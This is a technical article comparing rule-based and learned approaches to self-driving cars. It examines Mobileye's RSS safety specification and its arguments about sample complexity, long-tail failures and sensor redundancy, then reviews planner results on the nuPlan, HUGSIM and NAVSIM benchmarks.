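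Mobileye's description of SuperVision gives no braking rates or response time, so outsiders can't tell whether the system keeps 116 metres behind another car at 108 km/h, as the open-source library's defaults require, or a gap closer to a human driver's. Carmakers can customise how the car behaves, including how it responds to other vehicles, roads and weather. Mobileye says the safety-critical elements stay the same, but doesn't specify which RSS values, if any, a carmaker may change.

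RSS has become less prominent in Mobileye's publicity. In November 2024, the standard company description at the end of a Mobileye press release listed RSS among its pioneering technologies. By February 2026, the version in a press release from the car-software company Elektrobit listed maps, radar and compound AI instead. But the new version also leaves out Mobileye's redundant sensing and customisation software, which both feature heavily in the annual report from the same period, and Mobileye's *AV Safety* page still listed RSS among the company's core technologies in August 2026, so the shorter description looks like a change in marketing.

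Mobileye recently changed its planner by adopting self-play training, but it kept its specification and a separate safety layer.

### Dropping a specification and never having had one

Tesla deleted hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but its own account gives no evidence that it had tried formal safety rules and abandoned them. Elluswamy contrasts the new network with separate modules and hand-written cost functions, and mentions neither RSS nor any other formal specification.

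A cost function gives each possible trajectory penalties for things like discomfort, delay or entering the oncoming lane, and the car takes the trajectory with the lowest total. In Elluswamy's puddle example, engineers would have to decide how heavily to penalize entering the oncoming lane relative to driving through water. Any penalty can be outweighed if the alternatives score badly enough, whereas a specification such as RSS sets a limit that no amount of comfort or progress can outweigh. A cost function has no such limit, so replacing it with a network changes how the car chooses a trajectory but doesn't remove a hard limit.

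Waymo discarded some hand-built structure, including its many specialised modules, but it still wants fixed limits on the resulting system. It doesn't mention using RSS in either of its two accounts, so its learned checker isn't evidence that RSS failed at Waymo.

Nvidia is the least clear case. In 2019, it announced its own formal collision-avoidance model, the Safety Force Field. Nvidia still uses hand-written safety rules, but its June 2026 account of them doesn't mention that model, so it's unclear whether the classical stack still uses it.

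## Mobileye's argument against a single end-to-end network

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote the original RSS paper, have argued since 2016 that a single end-to-end network is the wrong way to build a driverless car. Shashua co-founded Mobileye and Shalev-Shwartz is its chief technology officer, so they are also defending the company's products. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Mobileye founder Amnon Shashua to step down as CEO* that Shashua would step down as chief executive once the company appointed a successor.

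### Neither sufficient nor necessary

In September 2023, as Tesla prepared to switch to end-to-end driving, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) argued in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that the approach was neither sufficient nor necessary. They considered it insufficient because a self-driving system needs transparency, controllability and a very long mean time between failures (MTBF).

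Mobileye illustrates transparency with a residential street lined with parked cars. A slower car is less likely to hit a child who runs out, but it holds up the traffic behind it. Mobileye wants society to settle this trade-off through regulation, and finds it hard to see how regulators could dictate an end-to-end network's behaviour in every situation. A rule outside the network could partly address this: if a regulator set a maximum speed beside parked cars, a separate program could enforce it whatever planner the car used. Mobileye's own planner is now learned too, so regulators can't read its choices directly either, except where RSS limits them.

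Controllability means that engineers can fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the car worse elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" because a network can get worse at old tasks when engineers train it on new ones. They cite evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 got worse as the company tried to improve it. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, by contrast, claims that training on all the difficult cases together stops a fix in one place from breaking something elsewhere. A modular stack still has the problem, since its object detector is also a network that can get worse when retrained, but engineers can test the new detector against labelled recordings before it affects any driving.

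From one live demonstration by Elon Musk, a tiny sample, they estimated that Tesla's mean time between failures (MTBF) was about an hour. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) used public data showing that drivers made a critical intervention about every 300 miles, or roughly every ten hours, though some of those interventions may not have prevented a crash. Mobileye's target in its work with carmakers is ten million hours, a million times longer. Both Tesla figures are now old, and by mid-2026 Tesla was running some taxis with nobody at the wheel.

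Mobileye argues that driving doesn't require one giant network. When a user asks ChatGPT to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it writes a short program to calculate the answer. That makes it a compound AI system, and Mobileye argues that a car should likewise calculate whatever it can calculate exactly. This is a good reason to use a formula for the safe following distance, but it doesn't help with many of the decisions that drew companies to end-to-end learning, because nobody has a formula for whether a worker at the kerb is about to step out.

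Even if both of Mobileye's claims are correct, end-to-end learning could still be the fastest way to build most of a safe driving system, with other safeguards added. A stronger objection would be that a single network needs far more data than a system of separate components.

### How many examples a network needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made that objection mathematically in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to learn a task to a given accuracy, or to check that a system has learned it.

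Let ε be the failure rate the car must achieve. Suppose engineers can see only whether the whole system failed, and want to tell a rate of ε from 2ε. Even at the higher rate, they would see on average only one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples, or one in five million if ε is one in ten million. According to the paper, training such a system is likely to take several orders of magnitude more data than checking it.

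The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) called a later version of this argument a straw man, because nobody had said that cars must drive for a billion hours before going on sale. But the same arithmetic applies to any company that wants to know how often its cars fail, whatever regulators require.

Breaking a failure into parts can reduce the number of examples. Suppose the car hits another vehicle only if it fails to detect the vehicle (z₁) and the vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead (z₂). Then:

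P(failure) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ given z₂)

The 2016 paper assumes that a vehicle in a dangerous position is no harder to detect than one anywhere else, because vehicles in dangerous positions are close and unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. If the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, and one vehicle in 100 is in a dangerous position, then at most one vehicle in a million is both in a dangerous position and missed. Engineers could establish both of the starting figures from tens of thousands of examples.

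The probability shrinks further if more things must go wrong together, for instance if the radar must also miss the vehicle. Suppose there are T such failures, and the earlier ones raise the probability of each by at most a factor of c. The probability of all T is then at most c^T times the product of their separate probabilities. With three failures at one in a million each and c = 1.1, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The paper claims that end-to-end learning can need exponentially more examples because this bound shrinks exponentially as T grows, while the number of examples needed for the separate components hardly changes.

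The formula also allows for uncertainty in the separate estimates. If engineers test two components on a million examples and neither fails, they can be 95% confident that each fails at most about 15 times in a million. With c = 1, both would fail together at most about twice in ten billion. If the engineers had recorded only joint failures, they could claim only that both fail together at most about 12 times in a million.

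The whole improvement depends on c, and engineers can't determine its value from a million examples without a failure. They can check it for z₁ and z₂ by measuring how often the detector misses vehicles directly ahead. Some vehicles would probably break the assumption. An overturned lorry, for example, is more likely to be lying across the road than at the side of it. Measuring c is much harder for two components that each almost never fail.

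By 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz were stating as a general fact that each subsystem needs exponentially less data than a single network. The 2016 paper shows this only for particular cases, and mainly for checking a system rather than training it.

Recent theory on training is more mixed. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies systems that reach an answer in several steps by applying the same learned function repeatedly, as a language model does. It compares training on every step with training on the final answer alone. It reports that, for a broad class of functions, the number of steps does not affect how much data is needed when the learner sees every step. With only final answers, the amount of data needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

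The gap could still be enormous when high accuracy is required. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that for M steps and an error rate of ε, training on final answers takes at most roughly 40M/ε times as many examples as training on every step to an error rate of ε/24. With three steps and an error rate of one in ten million, that upper limit is 1.2 billion times as many examples, though the real gap could be much smaller.

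Learning to give only the final answer is sometimes easier than learning the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a set of functions that are hard to tell apart after one step but all give the same answer after two, so a learner that needs only the answer requires no examples. Similarly, a car must stop for both a lorry and a tractor in its path, so a network that only has to stop needn't learn to distinguish them.

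### Bias, variance and the tractor at the roadside

In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz restated the argument in terms of bias and variance. Bias is error that arises because a model can't fully represent the world, and variance is error that arises because it fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. A sensing state adds bias because its list of objects leaves out some of what the cameras recorded, but it reduces variance because the planner learns from a short list instead of millions of pixels. An end-to-end network avoids that bias but needs far more data to reduce its variance.

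Mobileye concedes that this contrast is too simple. A network small enough to run on a car's computer also has bias, and an engineered system can include a component that bypasses the sensing state. Mobileye also cites Waymo as proof that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for driverless cars.

Mobileye's best example is a tractor parked at the side of the road. Human drivers usually pass it without reacting, so a network that learns only to copy their steering and braking learns almost nothing about tractors from the recording. It has to learn about them from the much rarer recordings in which a tractor is directly ahead. For a network that must also list every vehicle in view, each parked tractor is a useful example. If cars pass 1,000 parked tractors for every one they have to brake for, this second network has about 1,000 times as many examples of tractors to learn from.

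But engineers can use this remedy and keep end-to-end training. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that a network with one output for control and another for the sensing state is still technically end-to-end. They suspected that Tesla was building such a network, because its cars displayed nearby vehicles on their screens and the company had bought 2,000 lidars, which could provide accurate training data. Elluswamy has since said that Tesla's network can produce sensing outputs. The tractor example is therefore a strong argument only against networks that learn from driving commands alone.

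Mobileye also disputes the claim that end-to-end driving eliminates hand-written "glue code" and its bugs, arguing that the code has moved into the preparation of training data. Many drivers roll past stop signs, so Tesla had to remove recordings of rolling stops from its training data. A bug in the program that selects those recordings could teach the car to roll past stop signs, even if the driving software itself had no bugs. Mobileye thinks such bugs may be harder to find than bugs in ordinary code.

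In their 2024 slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that imitation training favours "common & incorrect" behaviour over "rare & correct" behaviour, because it rewards a network for predicting what people usually do. They present RSS as the way to separate the two. RSS can do this for tailgating, but it concerns collisions between road users, so it wouldn't forbid a rolling stop at an empty junction with a clear view. Mobileye needs another rule or a training reward for that, as Tesla does. Mobileye also labels much of its training data automatically, and bugs in that process can affect its cars too.

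The slides also include a theorem about combining sensors. Suppose the camera, radar and lidar each independently give a wrong answer with a small probability ε. The network can read the radar and lidar answers directly but has to combine three inputs to work out the camera's answer. If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to around ε².

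A single network trained on all the inputs soon learns to follow the radar and lidar, and is then right almost every time. Few examples remain that could teach it to use the camera, so learning to use it takes about 1/ε times as long as it would with the camera alone, where ε is the error rate when following the radar and lidar. With one error in 1,000, it takes 1,000 times as long. In its slides, Mobileye calls this the shortcut learning problem. Engineers could reduce it by training the camera part first, or by hiding the radar and lidar data in some of the examples. The problem hardly applies to Tesla, which Mobileye describes in the same slides as using only cameras.

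### The long-tail calculation

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a company whose cars fail once in a million hours and that wants to reach one failure in ten million hours by fixing problems as they occur. It has a million cars, each driving for an hour a day, and 1,000 rare situations each cause a failure with probability 10⁻⁹ per hour. Together, these situations cause one failure a day across the fleet, and the company must fix 900 of them to reach its target. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz assume that engineers can fix each situation as soon as it occurs without creating a new problem, and conclude that the work would take around three years.

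That estimate treats failures as if they kept arriving at about one a day. In fact, once 500 situations remain, the fleet has one failure every two days, and once 100 remain, one every ten days. With n situations left, the average wait for the next failure is 1,000/n days. The total wait is therefore:

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 2,300 days

That is more than six years, so Mobileye's assumptions support a stronger conclusion than the one it drew. The first 500 fixes take just under two years, and the last 100 take about as long.

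The result changes much more if one fix can solve several problems. Suppose that the 1,000 situations fall into groups of ten similar ones, such as ten kinds of vehicle with an overhanging load, and that training on one example fixes the whole group. The company then has to find only 90 groups, and each group turns up ten times as often as a single situation.

| Situations solved by each fix | Fixes needed | Expected time |
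|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2,298 days (6.3 years) |
| 10 | 90 | 226 days |
| 100 | 9 | 19 days |

If half the fixes failed, each of these times would double. The total also depends on how the failures are distributed. If ten equally common situations caused 90% of the failures, the fleet would find all ten in about a month, and fixing them would be enough to reach the target. A larger fleet would also shorten the total. Tesla reports 500 years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours. If all of that driving could reveal failures, the 6.3 years would shrink to less than a year and a half.

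Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows what the long tail looks like. Their example therefore shows that fixing failures one at a time could be very slow, but not that end-to-end driving has to improve that way. Advocates of end-to-end driving expect what a network learns from one failure to generalise to others. Nvidia's researchers found that doubling the training data reduced a network's average trajectory error by less than 3%, which is discouraging, but average error may be a poor measure of rare failures.

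Mobileye has since proposed a way to speed up the search. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe that real systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. In a companion article, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they recommend separating finding failures from fixing them, using an in-house AI agent called Meteor. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* introduces Meteor alongside a second tool, Genario.

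In the calculation above, all the time is spent waiting for failures to occur, so a tool that found them a hundred times faster would cut the 6.3 years to about three weeks. Tesla could use such a tool too, and already alters recordings to create difficult situations in simulation. So if Meteor works well, it weakens the long-tail argument against end-to-end driving. But neither company can be sure that its tools will find kinds of failure that its recordings and simulations don't contain.

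### Two sensing systems

Mobileye's main answer to rare perception failures is redundancy. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua estimates that American drivers have one injury accident in about 50,000 hours, assuming an average speed of 10 mph. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each operating five hours a day, would drive 500,000 hours daily. The fleet would have an injury accident every day if the robotaxis were ten times as safe as human drivers, and about every hundred days if they were a thousand times as safe.

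Shashua considers a thousandfold improvement over human drivers the minimum for a large fleet, which means one accident in 50 million hours. His figure for human drivers, one accident in 50,000 hours, depends heavily on the assumed speed. At 30 mph, the same statistics give one accident in about 18,000 hours. Mobileye's 2017 target of one crash per billion hours was stricter than Shashua's minimum.

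Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validating a complete system requires hundreds of millions of hours of data. To avoid collecting that much, Mobileye divides its sensors between two complete systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings and applies RSS to it. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate fleet of test cars for each system, and estimates that validating the systems separately takes tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

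Shashua compares this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone. The probability that both crash at once is probably the product of their separate probabilities. If each sensing system misses something critical once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both do so in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. This slightly overstates the risk, because two failures in the same hour may not happen at the same moment.

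In Mobileye's 2017 voting scheme, three systems judge whether an action is safe. If each system has a probability p per hour of a miss and the same probability of a ghost, the combined failure rate is at most 6cp², where c again allows for dependence between the systems. With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in roughly 77,000 hours. Mobileye therefore put the validation needed at around 10⁵ hours instead of 10⁹, though engineers would need about 230,000 error-free hours to be 95% confident that a system met this standard.

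### When both systems fail for the same reason

The table again covers two hypothetical systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, but now some of each system's failures have a cause that affects both.

| Share of each system's failures that affect both | Joint failures per hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion hours |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | About 900 million hours |
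| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | About 100 million hours |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | About 10 million hours |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1 million hours |

If even one failure in 10,000 affects both systems, the car misses the target of 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures do, the joint failure rate is 1,000 times the product of the two systems' failure rates, so c is about 1,000 instead of 1.1.

Engineers would probably not discover this in 100,000 hours of testing, because they would expect each system to fail only about once in that time. If 1% of failures were shared, they would need about ten million hours to expect to see one. Showing directly that shared failures happen less than once in a billion hours would take billions of hours of testing, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

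Mobileye argues that the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. In fog, a camera may miss a vehicle while a lidar detects one that isn't there. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but they don't show that fewer than one in 10,000 failures are shared.

Training may also link the two systems. The 2024 slides suggest using a powerful lidar to help label training data automatically. If that lidar missed a certain kind of dark, low object, the labels would leave it out, and a camera network trained on them might learn to ignore it too.

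John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that software failures are independent in a 1986 experiment. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. Most programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, largely because different programmers mishandled the same difficult cases.

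Cameras and radar differ more than those programs did, since they measure different things, but the experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Engineers also can't assume a fixed value for c, such as ten. If a few difficult situations always cause both systems to fail, c grows as engineers fix other failures, because the predicted rate of joint failures falls while the actual rate hardly changes.

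Combining the systems can also introduce new faults. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, argued in an article carried by MacSurfer that the code for combining sensor data would have its own bugs, so the amount of testing would grow again. Mobileye keeps its two systems separate for longer than most companies do, but some component still has to determine what the car does when their outputs conflict.

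### Primary, guardian and fallback

Three systems can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, by majority vote. But if one system detects a lane bending left, a second detects a straight lane and a third detects a lane bending right, there is no majority, and averaging the three could put the car on a path that matches none of them.

Mobileye's solution is called primary–guardian–fallback. The primary system produces an answer, such as the position of the lane or a trajectory, and the guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. If it is valid, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's answer. According to Mobileye, this is the same as a majority vote when the question is yes-or-no. For example, if the camera is the primary and the radar is the guardian, the car uses their answer when they agree. When they disagree, it uses the answer from the lidar, the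 fallback, which must match one of the other two.

The final answer can be wrong in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects its answer, but the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian mistakenly rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires at least two failures. If each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the total probability is at most about 3ε². If each system fails once in 10,000 hours, the car fails about once in 33 million hours at most. But if the primary and guardian both fail in the same situation, and that situation arises once in a million hours, the car fails at least that often, however good the fallback is.

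Mobileye intends the scheme for unpredictable errors. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* explains that Mobileye treats reproducible errors differently. If the car fails to recognise a baby on the road and engineers can reproduce the error on a test track, Mobileye considers the risk unreasonable and must eliminate it, however rarely babies lie on roads. It considers two tyres going flat at once a reasonable risk.

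*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a high mean time between failures (MTBF) critical but not sufficient. A company could also apply this standard to an end-to-end network by testing it on a track with a dummy in the road, but a modular stack would make it easier to find out whether the detector or the planner caused a failure.

### Mobileye's interests and its own use of end-to-end learning

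Mobileye gains commercially if carmakers accept its case for compound systems. It entered 2026 with a projected $24.5 billion in revenue over eight years, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). Nvidia now offers a rival product built around its end-to-end model, Alpamayo, as Techtime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye* describes. Popa notes that Mobileye's planned robotaxi service will also compete with carmakers that buy its self-driving system.

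The claim that a giant network is overkill also suits Mobileye's hardware. In the 2024 slides, Mobileye rates its EyeQ6 High chip at 34 trillion operations per second, compared with 275 trillion for Nvidia's Orin, but argues that Orin is only about twice as fast on a standard image-recognition network. These interests are a reason to examine Mobileye's assumptions, though they don't invalidate the mathematics. Its argument depends on independence, for example, which its published figures don't test.

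Mobileye has itself adopted more end-to-end learning. The same slides present a network trained end-to-end to turn camera images into a list of road users. The network also outputs driving commands directly, which the slides describe as acceptable as a "low MTBF redundant component". Even a system that fails often can be a useful backup if its failures are independent of the main system's. But the same network produces both outputs, so if it doesn't recognise a vehicle, both could fail to account for it. By July 2025, Mobileye was describing compound AI as "a blend of flexible end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms".

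Mobileye extended its use of learning with the self-play planner it presented in January 2026. Shashua said that planning needs much more data than perception because a car's actions change what other road users do. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports Shashua's claim that the company can simulate a billion hours of training overnight. The million cars in the long-tail example would need 1,000 days to drive that many hours.

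Mobileye can simulate so much because its planner takes a sensing state as input. Its simulator has to generate only positions, speeds and road layouts, whereas Tesla's has to generate video for eight cameras. This argument for a sensing state is more practical than the 2016 theorem and doesn't require failures to be independent. However, the simulated road users must behave like real ones, and the planner can't learn to use details that the sensing state leaves out.

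## Hand-written and learned planners compared on benchmarks

All four companies compared earlier now train their planners, but this doesn't show that learned planners drive better than hand-written ones. A fair test gives both the same information about the road and measures how well each drives. Researchers have run such tests mainly in simulation, and the results depend heavily on the scoring and training methods.

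### Why open-loop scores mislead

Many studies score a planner open-loop, by the distance between its plan and the path a human driver took in a recording. A network can do well on this test without camera images or any other sensor data about its surroundings. One small network of this kind, Ego-MLP, has an average error of 35 centimetres on nuScenes, compared with 66 for UniAD, according to figures in Look. Such models, which Sural and Rajkumar call "blind", do well because a car's present motion largely determines where it will be over the next three seconds.

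*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with better open-loop scores can drive worse. The study used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. One of its networks, PDM-Open, receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own motion, so it has no information about other traffic. It scored 86 out of 100 open-loop, the best result in the study, but no more than 54 when it controlled the car. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the car ahead, scored only 38 open-loop but 76 or 77 when driving.

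In one scenario, IDM got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human driver, but it stayed safely on the road and scored high in closed-loop evaluation. PDM-Open started in the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road.

### nuPlan since 2023

Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to make fifteen candidate trajectories. It then simulates each for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

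PDM-Closed scored 93 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 92 when other cars reacted. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. Even plain IDM, the formula PDM-Closed was built on, beat it. All the planners received a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, but PDM-Closed also benefited from a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own and from reacting cars that followed IDM.

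Learned planners have since caught up with hand-written ones. The table gives closed-loop scores on Val14, the scenarios Dauner and colleagues used, and on Test14-hard, a harder set.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan (2026) | Hand-written | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
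| Diffusion Planner (2025) | Learned by imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Mosaic (2026) | Hand-written and learned | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | – |
| DriveRL (2026) | Learned by practice | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

DriveRL, the planner that taught the camera-based system *DriveZero*, learned by reinforcement learning in simulation and never imitated a human trajectory. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner. At each step, it discards any plan that it predicts would cause a collision and takes the better of those that remain. Its Val14 scores are almost the same as DriveRL's. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that one can't tell from such a hybrid's score how much of its skill was learned.

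The gap on Test14-hard exaggerates PDM-Closed's weakness, because researchers built that set from scenarios it handled poorly. But PDM-Closed also does badly on interPlan, a separate test of unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that its score fell from 92 to 42. It scored zero where crashed cars blocked the way. Mosaic reached 54 on interPlan, and the self-play planner in *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 71.

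Hand-written planners still do well in some tests. In simulated work zones, *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that PDM-Closed beat three purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points, although a hybrid did best. Those three had all learned by imitation, so the result doesn't show that DriveRL would have failed there. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer rule-based planner that clearly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. Overall, learned planners that practised in simulation did better on nuPlan than those that copied recorded drivers, and they needed engineers to write rewards for good driving.

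### Sixteen planners on the same perception

The planners in those tests were given the exact position of everything around them, whereas a planner in a real car has to work with the output of its perception software. Look therefore replaced UniAD's learned planner with his sixteen textbook planners, keeping UniAD's perception frozen.

The main test used HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives as photorealistic scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves. It also inserts cars that stand still, drive ahead, approach, cross or steer at the self-driving car. *PlanWAM* (2026) lists its 436 scenarios as 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme. The easy ones have no inserted car, and most of those in the extreme ones try to hit the self-driving car. Each run receives a score from 0 to 100, which is 100 times:

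R × average of [ NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C) / 7 ]

R is the share of the route the car completes. The rest of the formula is the average, over the run, of scores for avoiding collisions (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

Each textbook planner combines a way of choosing a path with a way of choosing the motion along it. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* searches a grid for the shortest route around them, hybrid A* does the same using only curves a car can drive, and RRT* grows a tree of random branches. To choose the motion, a lattice planner compares many sampled trajectories, while an optimiser adjusts the controls of a simple car model over three seconds. The distance–time search is the grid method from the first cut-in example. The dynamic window method considers only speeds and turns that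 the car can reach within half a second, and rejects any that would leave it unable to stop before an obstacle.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The textbook planners scored as follows.

| Path | Lattice | Optimiser | Distance–time search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
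| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. Picking the best of sixteen after the test inflates its apparent gain, but that gain of 9.7 points is almost seven standard errors, and another planner gained 9.0 points. Look also did no tuning on HUGSIM. All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route.

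The best planner's advantage varied with the kind of car it met.

| Inserted car | Gain, with standard error | Hybrid A* with optimiser | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
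| Steering at the self-driving car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. In one scenario, a car stood 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner treated it as an obstacle and passed on the left. The textbook planner also checks its path against UniAD's forecasts of where moving cars will be, which helps with oncoming traffic. But those forecasts don't include cars turning towards the self-driving car, so the check doesn't help against an attacker. In the scenarios where the textbook planner did worst compared with UniAD's, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already gone past when the attacker arrived, while the textbook planner was still in the attacker's path.

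UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was to blame. Running the planners on the cars' true positions would have helped to separate the two causes, but Look didn't do this.

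The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's planner, but caution alone doesn't explain its gain. It gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed over the first four seconds, and only 4.0 points where it was much slower.

An earlier benchmark, NeuroNCAP, gave a similar result. According to Look, a simple braking rule applied to UniAD's detections scored higher than UniAD's planner, though NeuroNCAP didn't test a complete hand-written planner.

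Look tested only one end-to-end model, UniAD, which dates from 2023. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scores 44.9 on the same scenarios, although the best textbook planner beats it in the hard tier, by 34.8 to 30.6. HUGSIM's scoring also ignores driving direction, so planners lose no points for swerving into the oncoming lane. nuPlan penalises this, and the same textbook planner scored 81.6 there on Val14 with replayed traffic, below the simpler lattice planner's 90.0. Some of the gain on HUGSIM may therefore come from manoeuvres that would be illegal or dangerous on a real road.

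The textbook planners also get all their information about the road from a trained network. They left the route more often in turns because UniAD's road map often missed the branch they needed. Look's experiment therefore supports using a hand-written planner on top of learned perception, but it provides little evidence about a fully hand-written system.

### The newest leaders and their hand-written parts

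The best recent HUGSIM results come from learned planners. In *Argus*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) report a score of 53.6 on the 436 scenarios, compared with 36.1 for the best other camera-based planner they tested. They give every scenario equal weight, whereas Look gives equal weight to each source of recordings and each tier. UniAD scores 29.8 with their averaging and 32.0 with his, a difference much too small to explain the gap between 53.6 and 41.8. Xiong and colleagues report 54.8 under their own protocol, for a system that also trained on images from HUGSIM.

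Argus learned to drive through five million hours of self-play, seeing only simple coloured drawings of the road. Yin and colleagues then trained it on 25 hours of reconstructed camera images so that it could recognise the same scenes when they looked realistic. Argus was not trained to copy human trajectories, but engineers wrote its rewards, which penalise collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Its planner receives lists of learned numbers instead of detected objects, so Look couldn't connect his textbook planners to Argus as he did to UniAD.

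Hand-written rules have an even larger role in NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans on real recordings. Its first version multiplies penalties for collisions and leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. DriveZero proposes 64 trajectories, uses a trained network to predict how each would score on six hand-written measures, and picks the best according to the benchmark's formula. Rao and colleagues also train their planner on these measures. Engineers used the rules to teach the network which trajectories to prefer, though the rules no longer run as code in the car.

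On NAVSIM's first version, PDM-Closed scores 89.1 with perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and the human drivers score 94.8. Two learned planners score higher using only cameras, the larger DriveZero at 95.3 and Xiong and colleagues' planner at 95.5. The second version is harder and also starts the car from artificial positions off the recorded route. PDM-Closed scores 56.6 on it, the larger DriveZero 57.1 and Xiong and colleagues' planner 59.4. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that scores on this test vary by about a point between runs, so DriveZero's lead over PDM-Closed could be noise. DriveRL, a leading learned planner with the same perfect information as PDM-Closed, scores 55.6, so the rule-based planner from 2023 is still about as good on this test when both have the same inputs.

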